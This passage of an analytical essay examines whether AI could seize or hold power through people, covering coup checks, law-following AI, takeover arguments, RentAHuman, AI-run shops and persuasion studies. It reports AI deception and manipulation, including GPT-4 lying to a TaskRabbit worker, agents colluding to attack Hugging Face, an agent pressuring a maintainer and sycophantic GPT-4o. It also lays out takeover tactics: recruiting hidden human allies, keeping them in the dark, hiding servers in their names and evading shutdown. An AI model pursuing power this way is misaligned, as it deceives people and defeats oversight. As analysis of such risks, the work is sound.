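Another objection is that human refusal is too rare to be worth much. Replacing Trapp's battalion with machines, for example, would have changed little for the people of Józefów. But refusal has mattered most when the outcome was uncertain and officers were watching one another, as they were in Moscow. A coup in an established democracy would probably look more like Moscow than Józefów, so refusal may still be a valuable check on someone trying to seize power, even if it is a weak one on a tyrant who is already secure.

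A would-be dictator also has to trust his machines. In a comment on *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong post about the report, a reader argues that someone who seized power with AI would make it very easy for the AI to take that power, because he could no longer use people to control it. He would have the same problem as the ruler with a clever vizier in Egorov and Sonin, except that the AI would also be his whole army. That is a strong reason for a careful ruler not to try, but it is less reassuring for everyone else, since rulers aren't always careful.

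Machines need people to repair them, supply them with power and keep their software running, and those people can refuse. A ruler therefore can't replace everyone, but he may not need to. If he depends on 50 technicians instead of 50,000 soldiers, he can choose each of them for loyalty and pay them well. In the terms of selectorate theory, he would have shrunk his winning coalition.

### Building machines that refuse

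If people are no longer there to refuse illegal orders, perhaps AI agents could refuse them instead. *Law-Following AI* (2025), a law review article, proposes that AI agents should serve their principals loyally but only within the law, at least when they do government work. It contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would hurt their principal. A henchman might therefore look law-abiding for years.

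The proposal parallels American law for people, under which intermediaries have no duty to follow unlawful instructions and soldiers must disobey some unlawful orders, even from the president. Human officials also have to worry about going to prison, which machines don't. The article therefore recommends testing AI agents before they take up sensitive government posts, rather than relying on penalties afterwards. Congress could also declare any official act by an AI agent void unless the agent has passed such a test.

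The article acknowledges several difficulties. Someone has to decide which laws an AI agent must follow, since it matters far more that it refrains from murder than from jaywalking. Someone also has to decide what those laws mean, because an agent that relied on its own reading might reach a bizarre conclusion and act on it. It could instead predict what a court would decide, but many rules that bind a president never come before a court. The prediction would also have to exclude the chance of bribing the judge or getting a pardon.

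In the United States, the president has authority to interpret the law for the executive branch. If government AI agents deferred to the president's lawyers, those lawyers could approve a coup by the president. If the agents deferred to the courts instead, one ruling by a single judge might change how all of them behave. The article suggests giving such disputes to panels of judges chosen at random from around the country. Forethought similarly worries that any committee AI systems obeyed completely could stage a coup itself.

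A machine that obeys the law also won't necessarily refuse to do wrong. China's constitution allowed the government to declare martial law in parts of Beijing, and a court treated Xu's refusal as a crime. A law-following machine in his place might well have led the army into the city. *Law-Following AI* concedes that such systems could become tools of repression in an autocracy, and it argues for them mainly in republics.

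Even a machine with good rules can act only on what it knows. Forethought expects AI systems to have less context than people and to be easier to fool. Suppose a president orders troops to free the parliament building from terrorists who do not exist. A human soldier who arrives and finds only frightened politicians can work out what is going on, and he may already have heard from family in the city. A machine that gets its camera feeds and news through the president's office may have no way of checking. Forethought also acknowledges that developers cannot yet guarantee that a system will follow its rules in untested situations.

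Unlike many soldiers, copies of one AI system wouldn't need to see others refuse an order before refusing it themselves. If one copy judged an order illegal, the rest probably would too, and the whole force might stop at once. But a trick that fooled one copy would probably fool them all, and a president who disliked their refusal could have them retrained or buy a more obedient model. Forethought therefore recommends that armies buy AI from several independent suppliers and that no one person direct enough of it to stage a coup. It suggests, for example, putting junior officers in charge of small groups of autonomous weapons, so that a general who wanted to use many of them would still have to ask those officers.

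## The argument that an AI could hold power through people

In Forethought's scenarios, a human ruler uses AI systems to replace soldiers and officials. Other writers have imagined the reverse, in which an AI uses people to act on its behalf. They argue that an AI without a body could become powerful this way, because human leaders also leave nearly all physical work to others. Their argument is only about what an AI could do if it sought power, not whether any AI would seek it.

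### Three versions of the argument

Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) considers the objection that a person dropped among lions, with nothing to make weapons from, would be torn to pieces however clever he was. Alexander replied that a superintelligence, a mind much more intelligent than any human, would have a whole civilisation around it to manipulate. He wrote that Hitler used his skill as a speaker to take over a continent. Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown inventor of Bitcoin, posted its design to an internet forum and became a multibillionaire. Alexander argued that a superintelligence should be able to do at least as much.

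Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, dropped the assumption of superhuman intelligence. His argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) relies instead on a great many AIs, each able to do whatever a person can do working remotely from a computer. Karnofsky assumed that training such a system would take 10³⁰ calculations and that running it would take 10¹⁴ a second. The same computing power could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, or run 300 million copies for one year. The copies could recruit human allies through manipulation, deception, threats or sincere promises. The allies would rent servers and buy property in their own names, so the authorities might not notice that an AI controlled any of it.

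Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the shortest version of the argument in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence. They say an AI could get help by paying, blackmailing or tricking people, or just by asking, and they compare it to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. They also mention GPT-4o, a chatbot model that OpenAI withdrew in 2025, partly to replace it with one that flattered users less. So many users demanded GPT-4o back that some OpenAI researchers were surprised. They argue that if a model could win so many supporters without trying, a smart one that tried could win far more.

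The common argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Leaders exercise great power mainly by communicating with other people and by rewarding or threatening them.
2. None of this requires a body.
3. An AI could do it as well as a successful leader does.
4. So an AI could hold as much power as a successful leader.

Many examples of rulers and chief executives support the claim that leaders exercise power through other people. The claims about bodies and about what an AI could do need more examination.

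### Orders from a prison cell

Leaders do little of the physical work of carrying out their decisions. A few typed lines from Hitler were enough to authorise a programme that killed more than 70,000 people. Prison is a harder test of whether someone can hold power through others, because a prisoner has lost his freedom of movement and usually his legal income too.

In *Governance and Prison Gangs* (2011), the political economist David Skarbek explained how the Mexican Mafia, a Californian prison gang, collects a tax from drug dealers outside prison. The dealers pay because they expect to end up in jail, where the gang's members can hurt or protect them. The leaders can give orders from their cells, but they need other people to enforce them. An AI could threaten to publish somebody's secrets without any human help, but to threaten a beating, it would first have to pay or persuade someone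 to carry it out.

A body also makes its owner easier to trust. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a company benefits from being able to be sued, because people have more reason to trust a promise that a court can enforce. A human employer who cheats his staff may lose his house or go to prison. An AI is not a legal person and has no liberty to lose, so anyone who knowingly bargains with it has less reason to rely on its word.

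These examples support a weaker claim than the argument makes. A leader can exercise power from a desk or a prison cell, but usually only because other people can use force or go to court on the leader's behalf.

### Skill and position

If a stranger emailed every Starbucks store in America telling baristas to write messages on cups, the store managers would delete the email, even if it matched one from Brian Niccol word for word. Niccol's email works because he is the chief executive, and because the company pays the people who read it and can dismiss them. An AI that "communicates as well as a leader" may therefore be able to write what the leader writes but not get the same response.

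The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw a similar distinction between intelligence and power in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that the important question about an AI is how much power it has, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment", and that intelligence is only one source of power. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, a bank can keep refusing to open an account for an AI however intelligent the AI becomes.

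Hitler's career fits this distinction better than it fits Alexander's argument. He made speeches for more than 13 years before he took office, and the Nazi share of the vote fell from 37% to 33% between July and November 1932. He became chancellor the following January because conservative politicians, who thought they could control him, persuaded President Hindenburg to appoint him. His speeches had made him worth bargaining with, but he gained command of the government through the appointment.

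Nakamoto is a better example for Alexander, having succeeded without an office or even a known identity. But Nakamoto did more than write one post. Nakamoto also wrote the first software and spent about two years improving it with volunteers. Bitcoin then grew because each buyer expected others to want it, and Nakamoto, who had disappeared, had no say in what buyers did with it. The case shows that an anonymous person can become rich through the internet, which isn't the same as being able to direct people.

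Alexander answered Narayanan and Kapoor in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He accepted that comparisons of intelligence are often unclear, such as whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein. But he argued that Mozart was definitely cleverer than a tree shrew, and that anyone who refused to say so would make bad predictions about both. He thought the finer distinctions would hardly matter if the gap between AIs and people became that large.

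Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with Alexander about persuasion. They predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Alexander replied that there's no reason evolution would have pushed human abilities to the maximum. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that biology doesn't fix human ability, because people improve with training and better tools, including AI. Even if their prediction is right, it covers only part of what a leader does, because most intermediaries are paid and so aren't acting against their own interests.

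An AI could also gain influence without holding office by advising someone who does, since a well-informed subordinate can have what Aghion and Tirole call real authority. Suppose a minister learns for herself which projects are good only 5% of the time, her AI adviser learns this 95% of the time, and she accepts its proposals whenever she doesn't know herself. She would choose the project 5% of the time, the AI's proposal would go ahead about 90% of the time, and no project would go ahead the rest of the time. The AI would therefore choose about 95% of the projects that went ahead, even though the minister had the right to overrule it.

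This gives an AI real authority only over choices that the minister finds acceptable. If it proposed invading a neighbour to get more data centres, she would presumably notice. But it could steer her towards whichever acceptable project also served its own aims, and she might never find out. Alexander's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor suggests that such advice can spread before any institution approves it. He cites a study in which 76% of doctors said they used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals' involvement.

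### When the AI works for people

Economists have debated what happens when an AI works for a human principal but has aims of its own. In 2019, the researcher Paul Christiano suggested that people might gradually lose control of the world to AI systems good at seeking influence. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that this would require AIs to collect enormous agency rents, and that research on principals and agents gives no reason to expect rents that large.

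Hanson thought it plausible that rents grow roughly in line with the value of the work. If AIs made people twice as rich, the AIs might take about twice as much for themselves, and people would still be better off. He also pointed out that economists' models usually assume perfectly rational intermediaries, who are as clever as anyone can be, yet typically produce modest rents. He imagined a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers, and wrote that it was far from obvious that the child would do worse with clever ones.

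The example reminded Stuart Armstrong, another AI researcher, of several real child monarchs. In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* (2019), he mentioned Edward V of England, whose protector, Richard III, deposed and probably killed him, and a ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, whose chief administrator removed him after 36 days. Armstrong argued that economists find modest rents because they study places where courts punish serious betrayal. A commenter objected that a list of deposed children proves little, since adult rulers also get deposed. Armstrong hadn't counted whether children with clever advisers are deposed more often, which is the comparison that matters.

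In 2020, Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson argued that Hanson had misread Christiano, whose story needs only ordinary agency rents, the little extra an agent earns from each job. An AI could save these rents and use them later to gain influence. Economists' models measure how much an agent earns but leave out what he does with the money, so if a bodyguard spends his wages on a gun and shoots his employer, the loss doesn't count as an agency rent.

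Carlier and Davidson also doubted that the models could settle the question. In nearly all of them, the principal knows every action the intermediary could take, which rules out nasty surprises. After a long search, they found only two papers in which the principal reasoned less well than the intermediary. So although Hanson was right that nobody had shown clever intermediaries to be more dangerous, few people had studied the case that worried Christiano.

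### When people work for the AI

An AI that directed people would suffer control loss like any other principal, because its workers could misunderstand it, ignore it or cheat it. Hanson lists actions the principal can't see and unreliable information about results among the things that make these relationships harder. An AI could check every line of a report that somebody typed for it, but if it paid a man to deliver a parcel, its only evidence of the delivery might be his photograph of a doorstep.

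Karnofsky suggests that an AI could hold property in its allies' names, which could be expensive. Suppose an AI puts $1 million worth of servers in a man's name and pays him $100,000 a year to look after them. The servers are legally his, and the AI can't sue him if he sells them and stops answering messages. Ignoring interest, he earns more by staying honest only if he expects the arrangement to last more than ten years. A salary of $500,000 would cut that to two years, but most of it would be an agency rent. The AI could instead spread the servers among many people or, like La Boétie's tyrant, count on its allies being too implicated to go to the police.

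Promises about the distant future would be worth even less. Karnofsky imagines AIs telling people that AIs will probably end up in charge and will then treat those who helped them better. A sensible recruit would ask why the AIs would keep that promise once they no longer needed him. Small payments for small tasks avoid this problem, because the AI must pay for the first task if it wants the worker to do a second. Anonymous sellers on illegal websites also build reputations through customer ratings, though no court enforces their bargains.

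An AI could pretend to be a human-run business, such as a property company, to get help from people who would refuse if they knew they were helping an AI gain power. But the secret gets harder to keep as the number of recruits grows. Suppose each recruit independently has a 1% chance per year of discovering the truth and making it public. With 20 recruits, the secret has an 82% chance of lasting a year, but with 1,000 the chance is about 0.004%.

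The AI could tell each recruit only about his own task, so that discovering one recruit wouldn't expose the others. But people who don't know the purpose of an order can't adapt it when conditions change. Secrecy therefore suits small operations with simple tasks. To direct as many people as a ruler does, an AI would probably need many of them to know what they were serving and not mind.

Some people might not mind at all. The users who demanded GPT-4o back knew it was an AI, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. Their protest shows that people can become attached to an AI, but complaining to a company carries little risk, so we can't infer from it how many would have risked their jobs or freedom for the model.

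### Strangers hired online

The closest human parallel is the anonymous recruiter who hires strangers over the internet. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, people working for the Russian state have used messaging apps to hire residents of other European countries for arson, vandalism and spying. Security analysts call these recruits "disposable agents". In *Russia's Shadow War Against the West* (2025), Seth Jones of the Center for Strategic and International Studies counted 3 Russian attacks in Europe in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 34 in 2024. These counts also include other kinds of operation, such as damage to undersea cables.

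A case heard at the Old Bailey in London involved a full chain of delegation. In March 2024 a fire damaged a warehouse in Leyton, east London, that held supplies for Ukraine. Dylan Earl, a 20-year-old from Leicestershire, had arranged the fire for an online contact in the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, but did not go to the warehouse himself. He enlisted Jake Reeves, who helped to find the men who went.

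The Wagner contact lost some control. He complained afterwards that Earl had gone ahead too early and without his approval, and he balked at paying. The police arrested Earl within weeks, and Earl's other plans, including the kidnapping of a Russian exile, were never carried out. In October 2025 the judge sentenced Earl to 17 years in prison and Reeves to 12, but the contact was not on trial.

Other recruits have done no better. In December 2023 a court in Lublin, Poland, convicted 14 members of a ring that had been watching railway lines used to carry aid to Ukraine. Many of them had been recruited online. Court records understate how successful such operations are, because they omit recruits who aren't caught. Still, the pattern suggests that this kind of labour is cheap and unreliable, and that the recruiter can tolerate failures because someone else goes to prison for them.

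An AI could probably do much of what Earl's contact did, since the work consisted of sending messages and offering money. The contact didn't need an office or a known name. Earl knew he was dealing with Wagner and was keen to help. But the contact also had a state that supplied money and a base beyond the reach of the British police. An AI acting alone would have to find its own money and somewhere safe to run.

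The sabotage campaigns also require much less power than the argument concludes an AI could hold. Burning one warehouse helps Russia even if no other fire follows, so the recruiter can hire each person for a single job. A ruler needs the same tax collectors to keep coming to work. The European cases are therefore much better evidence that an AI could do harm through people than that it could govern them.

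### Many conversations and many attempts

An AI would also have some advantages over any human leader, most clearly that it could give its attention to many people at once. A chief executive would need decades to speak once to each of 100,000 workers. An AI running enough copies could talk to all of them in one afternoon and explain each task in whatever way suited the listener. It could therefore do without most middle managers and avoid much of the control loss they cause. But each worker could still misunderstand or ignore it, and somebody would have to pay for the large amount of computing power needed to hold so many conversations at once.

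Copies also matter because Alexander's examples are rare successes. Many men made angry speeches in 1920s Germany, and most of the thousands of digital currencies launched since Bitcoin are now worthless. Hitler and Nakamoto needed luck as well as skill. Someone equally skilful would usually have failed, so even a cleverer AI might achieve less than they did.

An AI with enough copies could try many times to gain power through people. If each attempt had a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, 10,000 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. But if each attempt also had a 1 in 100 chance of exposing the whole effort and ending it, the chance of succeeding before being exposed would be only about 1%. Many attempts therefore help an AI a great deal if failures go unnoticed or unpunished, but most of that advantage disappears if people learn from them.

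### Switching it off

A government that wants to stop an AI can also turn off the computers it runs on. Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for the AI but doesn't find it very reassuring. In one of his scenarios, companies run huge numbers of AIs because doing so is profitable, and the AIs behave well until they have somewhere safe to operate from. In another, people allow only a few AIs to exist. One breaks into enough servers to copy itself, then recruits a few people to rent more. To outsiders, the operation might look like a small firm trading shares.

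Where AIs are already widely used, they might not need human allies, because they could secretly use a company's servers while appearing to work for it. A lone AI that had to recruit people would need their help when it had the least to offer. An early recruit would risk prison for an employer that could disappear at any time. Later, when the AI had money and many supporters, it could pay people more but would need each of them less. Human movements face the same difficulty at the start, and some overcome it by finding a few believers who will work for almost nothing.

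Karnofsky also assumes that the AIs would coordinate with one another, including many that people were using to defend themselves. In that case, he argues, it wouldn't help that different companies and governments each had their own AI. If some AIs reported the others instead, the others would find it much harder to hide. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, say that keeping AI under control doesn't seem particularly difficult, and they think it doesn't depend on first giving AIs the right goals.

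### Using other AIs instead

An AI that can recruit other AIs may not need people for work done on a computer. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published by the research organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 700 agents took part. Of the 533 active on their shared message board as the attack accelerated, over 90% joined quickly and without pay, even though they recognised that the attack was unethical. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, which is evidence against the view that controlling AI is easy.

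## What AI systems have got people to do so far

People usually want a reason to help, whereas the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face joined in without pay. AI systems have got people to act by paying them, managing them, persuading them and, in one test, lying to them. Some people have also campaigned for an AI that had no plan to recruit them. In most of these cases a person chose the AI's goal, so they are better evidence of what an AI can get people to do than of what it would do with a goal of its own.

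### Paying strangers

On 1 February 2026 the software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his co-founder Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people for jobs the agents can't do themselves, such as collecting a parcel. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'* (Becher, 2026) explains that an agent can either message someone directly or post a listing and choose among the applicants. The site holds the payment until the agent accepts a photograph or other proof that the job is done.

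Semafor describes how an agent helping to run a convention noticed that beer was running low and paid a person to deliver some. The agent seems to have come up with the idea itself, but only as part of a job people had given it.

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, analysed all 303 public listings on the site on 20 February. About a third of them, 99, came through programmatic channels, which let software post a listing without using the website. One account, which sometimes called itself "Claude", posted 20 listings with a typical gap of 28 seconds. Another poster told workers to send their results to an address that worked only on the poster's own computer. These are signs of automation, but a person can write a short program to do the same, and Mehta and Deshkumar say they could not rule out humans behind the accounts.

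Workers had even less information about whether a poster was human. The site's data recorded the poster's type as "human" for 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 posted through programmatic channels.

The median offer was $25 per worker, excluding two joke listings that offered about a million dollars each, but few of the offers led to work. The paper gives the share of listings at least partly filled as "295/303 (97.4%)", which can't be right, because it also counts 168 listings as still open and 50 as cancelled, leaving only 85. The 295 is almost certainly the number of places filled. One listing can have many places, such as 500 for people to follow a social media account, and the 303 listings had 12,049 places between them. On that reading, posters had filled about 2.4% of the places, nine listings accounted for 194 of the 295, and most applicants earned nothing. (The paper elsewhere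 gives a rate of 0.8%, which fits neither count.)

Doing the work didn't guarantee payment either. One of the researchers followed an Instagram page, as a listing asked, and sent a screenshot as proof, but the poster never accepted the application or paid. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 had no recorded worker. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that posters often collect the work during the application stage and then disappear, though one trial can't show how often this happens. The worker bore the risk in this case, whereas economists usually worry that a hired worker will take the money without doing the job.

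Some listings asked for help with fraud, impersonation or fake popularity on social media. The paper's breakdown by type includes about 35 such listings, while its test of simple screening rules includes 51. The rules caught all 51 and flagged only one harmless listing, but the researchers wrote the rules after labelling the same listings, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones. A worker sees only the task, which can look innocent even when it is part of a fraud.

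RentAHuman has found far more workers than jobs for them. The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks* gave figures from RentAHuman's first days, and the site's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, gives the latest.

| Date in 2026 | People registered | Demand for their work |
|---|---|---|
| First days of February | 81,000 | About 80 active AI agents |
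| 20 February | 539,000 | 303 listings with 12,049 places |
| 11 March | Over 590,000 | 11,300 "bounties" |
| Late 2026 | Over 787,000 | No figure given |

The 11,300 "bounties" in Becher's article are probably places rather than separate listings. On 20 February the home page advertised 12,049 "total bounties", the same as the number of places that Mehta and Deshkumar found in 303 listings. There were about 1,800 registered people per listing in February and about 50 per place in March.

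Reece Rogers, a WIRED journalist, looked for work on the site for two days and earned nothing, as he describes in Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). According to Becher, Rogers heard little from the agents even after cutting his rate to $5 an hour. When they did contact him, he found human founders micromanaging supposedly independent bots to promote their own AI startups. Tani told reporters that people had completed more than 5,500 jobs by March, but nobody seems to have checked this figure independently.

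Liteplo also claims that the site reached $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue within two weeks, according to *RentAHuman*, a page published by Y Combinator, the startup investor that backed the site. The revenue is weak evidence that people did work through the site, because it also sells workers verified accounts for $9.99 a month, and about 2,000 subscriptions would account for the whole figure.

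In February The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* called the site probably just a gimmick. The site was still running in late 2026, but by then it was seeking human customers as well as AI agents. Its home page offered to put a customer's sign on a busy street corner, test an app or collect data. The page gave no count of completed jobs.

### Managing a shop

Unlike a stranger posting a listing on RentAHuman, a manager gives instructions with the company's authority. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents, has put some of them in charge of small businesses. It signed a three-year lease on a shop at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). The founders gave Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models, the goal of turning the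 money into a profitable business. The shop, Andon Market, opened on 1 April 2026.

News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) describes how Luna, an AI that runs a store, chose the stock, advertised jobs and interviewed about 20 people by video call with its camera off. It turned down computer science and physics students because they had never worked in a shop. When one applicant remarked that the camera was off, Luna replied, "I'm an AI. I have no face!" That applicant may not have known until then that Luna was an AI, but the people it went on to manage certainly knew.

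The staff legally work for Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. According to Fortune (2026), the company wrote that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone". The staff therefore follow Luna's instructions for much the same reason that baristas follow a store manager's. However well or badly Luna gives instructions, its authority comes from Andon Labs paying the staff.

Luna was a weak manager. It wrote a policy under which three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could bring a written warning, then lost track of it. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and Luna excused the lateness each time. Eventually Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for the staff handbook, according to Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human*. Luna found it and proposed a verbal warning. Andon Labs then told Luna that formal conversations with the employee had already taken place,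 and Luna recommended dismissal. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

In August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had fired a human employee, the first time, to its knowledge, that an AI boss had done so. LobsterBlog, a newsletter, objects that the company had made clear it wanted a dismissal and Luna just complied. That may be too harsh, since Andon Labs could have been supplying a fact that Luna needed, but the fact did change Luna's answer. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Andon Labs had the formal right to decide on this dismissal and much of the real authority over it.

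In the usual principal-agent problem, the employer can't see what the worker does, but Luna could tell when people arrived from clock-in times and a camera on the front door. Checks like these make people work only if they expect to lose something when caught, as Calvo and Wellisz's employees do, and Luna's staff had little reason to expect that. Luna answered 27 late arrivals with some version of "no worries", according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which summarises a New York Times report. Luna also approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop with no staff and forced it to close.

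Luna kept doing this with a newer model. In July, when it was running on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released in June, it recorded "no issue" after an employee opened the shop 91 minutes late.

Luna also posted an employee's salary where colleagues could read it, messaged staff late at night and offered one of them an advance on her wages from a payment account it didn't have. Kaia Rivera, who works in the shop, called Luna "probably the most lenient boss I have ever had" but said she had to "boss the boss" because it forgot things. Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that other workers called having an AI manager "nauseating and disgusting".

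The shop has lost money, though accounts differ on how much. Entrepreneur says it is down $62,000. LobsterBlog gives a remaining balance of $61,186, which would mean a loss of about $39,000. Someone may have mistaken the money left for the money lost. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) cites a report from SFGate, a local news site, whose visitor saw no customers there on a visit in September.

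Most of what we know about Luna comes from Andon Labs, which benefits from the attention. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except marketing. The company's reports of Luna's failures are probably more reliable than its claims that Luna works independently, although amusing failures attract attention too. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post on the shop's website written in Luna's voice, says that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, but the post alone is not enough evidence for that.

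Andon Labs also put an agent called Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm. According to Andon Labs' account, quoted in Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026), Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested a high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas displayed its strangest purchases to customers on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) was more positive about the café's first weeks, when curiosity probably brought in some of the customers.

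In Williamson's model, a chain of command loses some of what the person at the top intended, but in the café some of the errors began with the AI at the top, and the staff corrected them. An AI can apparently keep a small business going for months despite managing it badly, if its staff are sensible and somebody else covers the losses.

Earlier experiments had gone worse, with customers proving better at influencing the AI than it was at influencing them. In Project Vend, which Andon Labs ran with Anthropic, an agent called Claudius managed a vending machine in Anthropic's San Francisco office. At first it lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let staff talk it into steep discounts. Anthropic later put a second AI over it as chief executive, but this AI approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal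 persuaded a similar machine in their office to give away its entire stock.

RentAHuman says it has used its marketplace for an AI-managed laundromat. The company's description on Y Combinator's site includes no results, so this example adds little to what Andon Labs has reported.

### Persuading people

An AI without an employer's payroll may have to persuade people instead. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a preprint from researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, compared AI systems with champion debaters and professional canvassers. The AI systems were more persuasive than the debaters and nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at getting people to donate real money. In these experiments, the researchers set the goal.

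A ratio doesn't measure how much people gave up. If talking to a canvasser led people to give an average of 50p more than they otherwise would have, an AI nearly three times as effective would raise almost £1.50 extra per person. That would matter greatly to a charity with a million donors, but few of them would miss the money.

The result still counts against the view that AI can't be more persuasive than humans, because the AI beat trained people, including debate champions and canvassers. But Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about persuading people to act against their own interests. Giving to a good cause isn't clearly against the donor's interests, so their prediction could still be right.

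Changes of opinion after a conversation with an AI can last a month or more. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with about 77,000 people in Britain, in which roughly 40% of the change remained a month after the conversation. The techniques that made the AI more persuasive also made its claims less accurate. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found in 2024 that a conversation with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20% on average, and the effect hadn't clearly faded after two months.

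If an AI shifts opinion by 10 points and 40% of what remains survives each month, only 1.6 points are left after two months. A human campaign would have to send canvassers to every door again, but an AI could repeat the conversation for very little money, so fading is a smaller problem for the AI. People may get tired of the conversations, though, or stop answering.

An AI can change someone's opinion lastingly without gaining their obedience. A worker who accepts a boss's authority, in Simon's sense, has agreed in advance to a range of instructions, while a donor has agreed to only one request. If the AI next asked the donor to deliver a parcel or lie to her employer, it would have to persuade her again, and the effect on donations might not carry over. An experiment on obedience would have to give people a series of different and increasingly demanding requests, as Milgram's did.

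Some AI systems have got people to help just by asking. The non-profit Sage runs the AI Village, where several AI agents, each with its own computer, work towards a goal that people choose. In 2025 the goal was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. The agents organised an event in a San Francisco park, with human help, and 23 people came. They knew that AIs had invited them, which was presumably part of the appeal.

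Larger sums went to Truth Terminal, a chatbot with an account on X that the developer Andy Ayrey set up in 2024. The investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin after exchanging messages with it. That autumn an anonymous person created a digital currency based on one of the bot's running jokes, the bot promoted it, and buyers pushed the currency's market value to hundreds of millions of dollars. Many of them knew they were following an AI and bought because they expected others to buy too. But the bot wasn't acting alone, since Ayrey had trained it and controlled its access to the public. And like Satoshi Nakamoto, it couldn't tell the buyers what to do next.

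### The campaign for GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users began protesting that day, and campaigned under the slogan "keep 4o". Some said they had lost a friend, and others had built their work around the model. The protests led OpenAI to bring it back.

Huiqian Lai's 2026 study of 1,482 social media posts from the campaign found both kinds of complaint. Lai argues that OpenAI turned private disappointment into collective protest when it took away users' choice of model. This fits the idea that obedience is a coordination problem, although here people coordinated a protest. Users who might each have complained alone all lost the same thing on the same day, and could see online that thousands of others were angry.

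GPT-4o could have won this loyalty without planning to. OpenAI trains its chatbots partly on people's judgements of their answers, and people tend to prefer warm and flattering ones. In April 2025 the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users complained that it praised almost anything they said. OpenAI later said that it had given extra weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably contributed. Rewarding a model for pleasing people may therefore produce one that people will defend, even if neither the company nor the model was trying to create a movement.

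The campaign's power was also limited. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good, and did so on 13 February despite petitions and further protests. It said only 0.1% of users were still choosing the model each day, but with about 800 million people using ChatGPT every week, that could still have been several hundred thousand. Their protests had kept the model available for another six months, mostly because they were paying customers, but they could not keep it running once OpenAI decided to switch it off.

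In rare cases, people attached to a chatbot have gone much further than protesting online. Jaswant Singh Chail took a crossbow to Windsor Castle after his chatbot companion had encouraged him. But an AI that encourages someone with a plan isn't necessarily directing him.

### Lying and applying pressure

The best-known case of an AI deceiving someone into helping it comes from a test of GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether the model could gather resources and avoid being shut down. In one exercise, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked, apparently as a joke, whether it was a robot. The model claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker helped.

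Researchers did much of the work. They chose the goal, and one of them operated the site for the model because it couldn't use a web browser. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that they had also suggested TaskRabbit to it. But the model did produce a convincing lie, without being told to lie, when a direct question threatened its task. The worker would probably have solved the puzzle for an honest customer with poor eyesight, so he didn't have to do anything unusual.

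CAPTCHAs are no longer a good measure of what AI systems need people for, and much more capable models now work without somebody operating the browser for them. People may still resist them. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent had pressured a software maintainer, who refused.

### People who serve an AI's own aim

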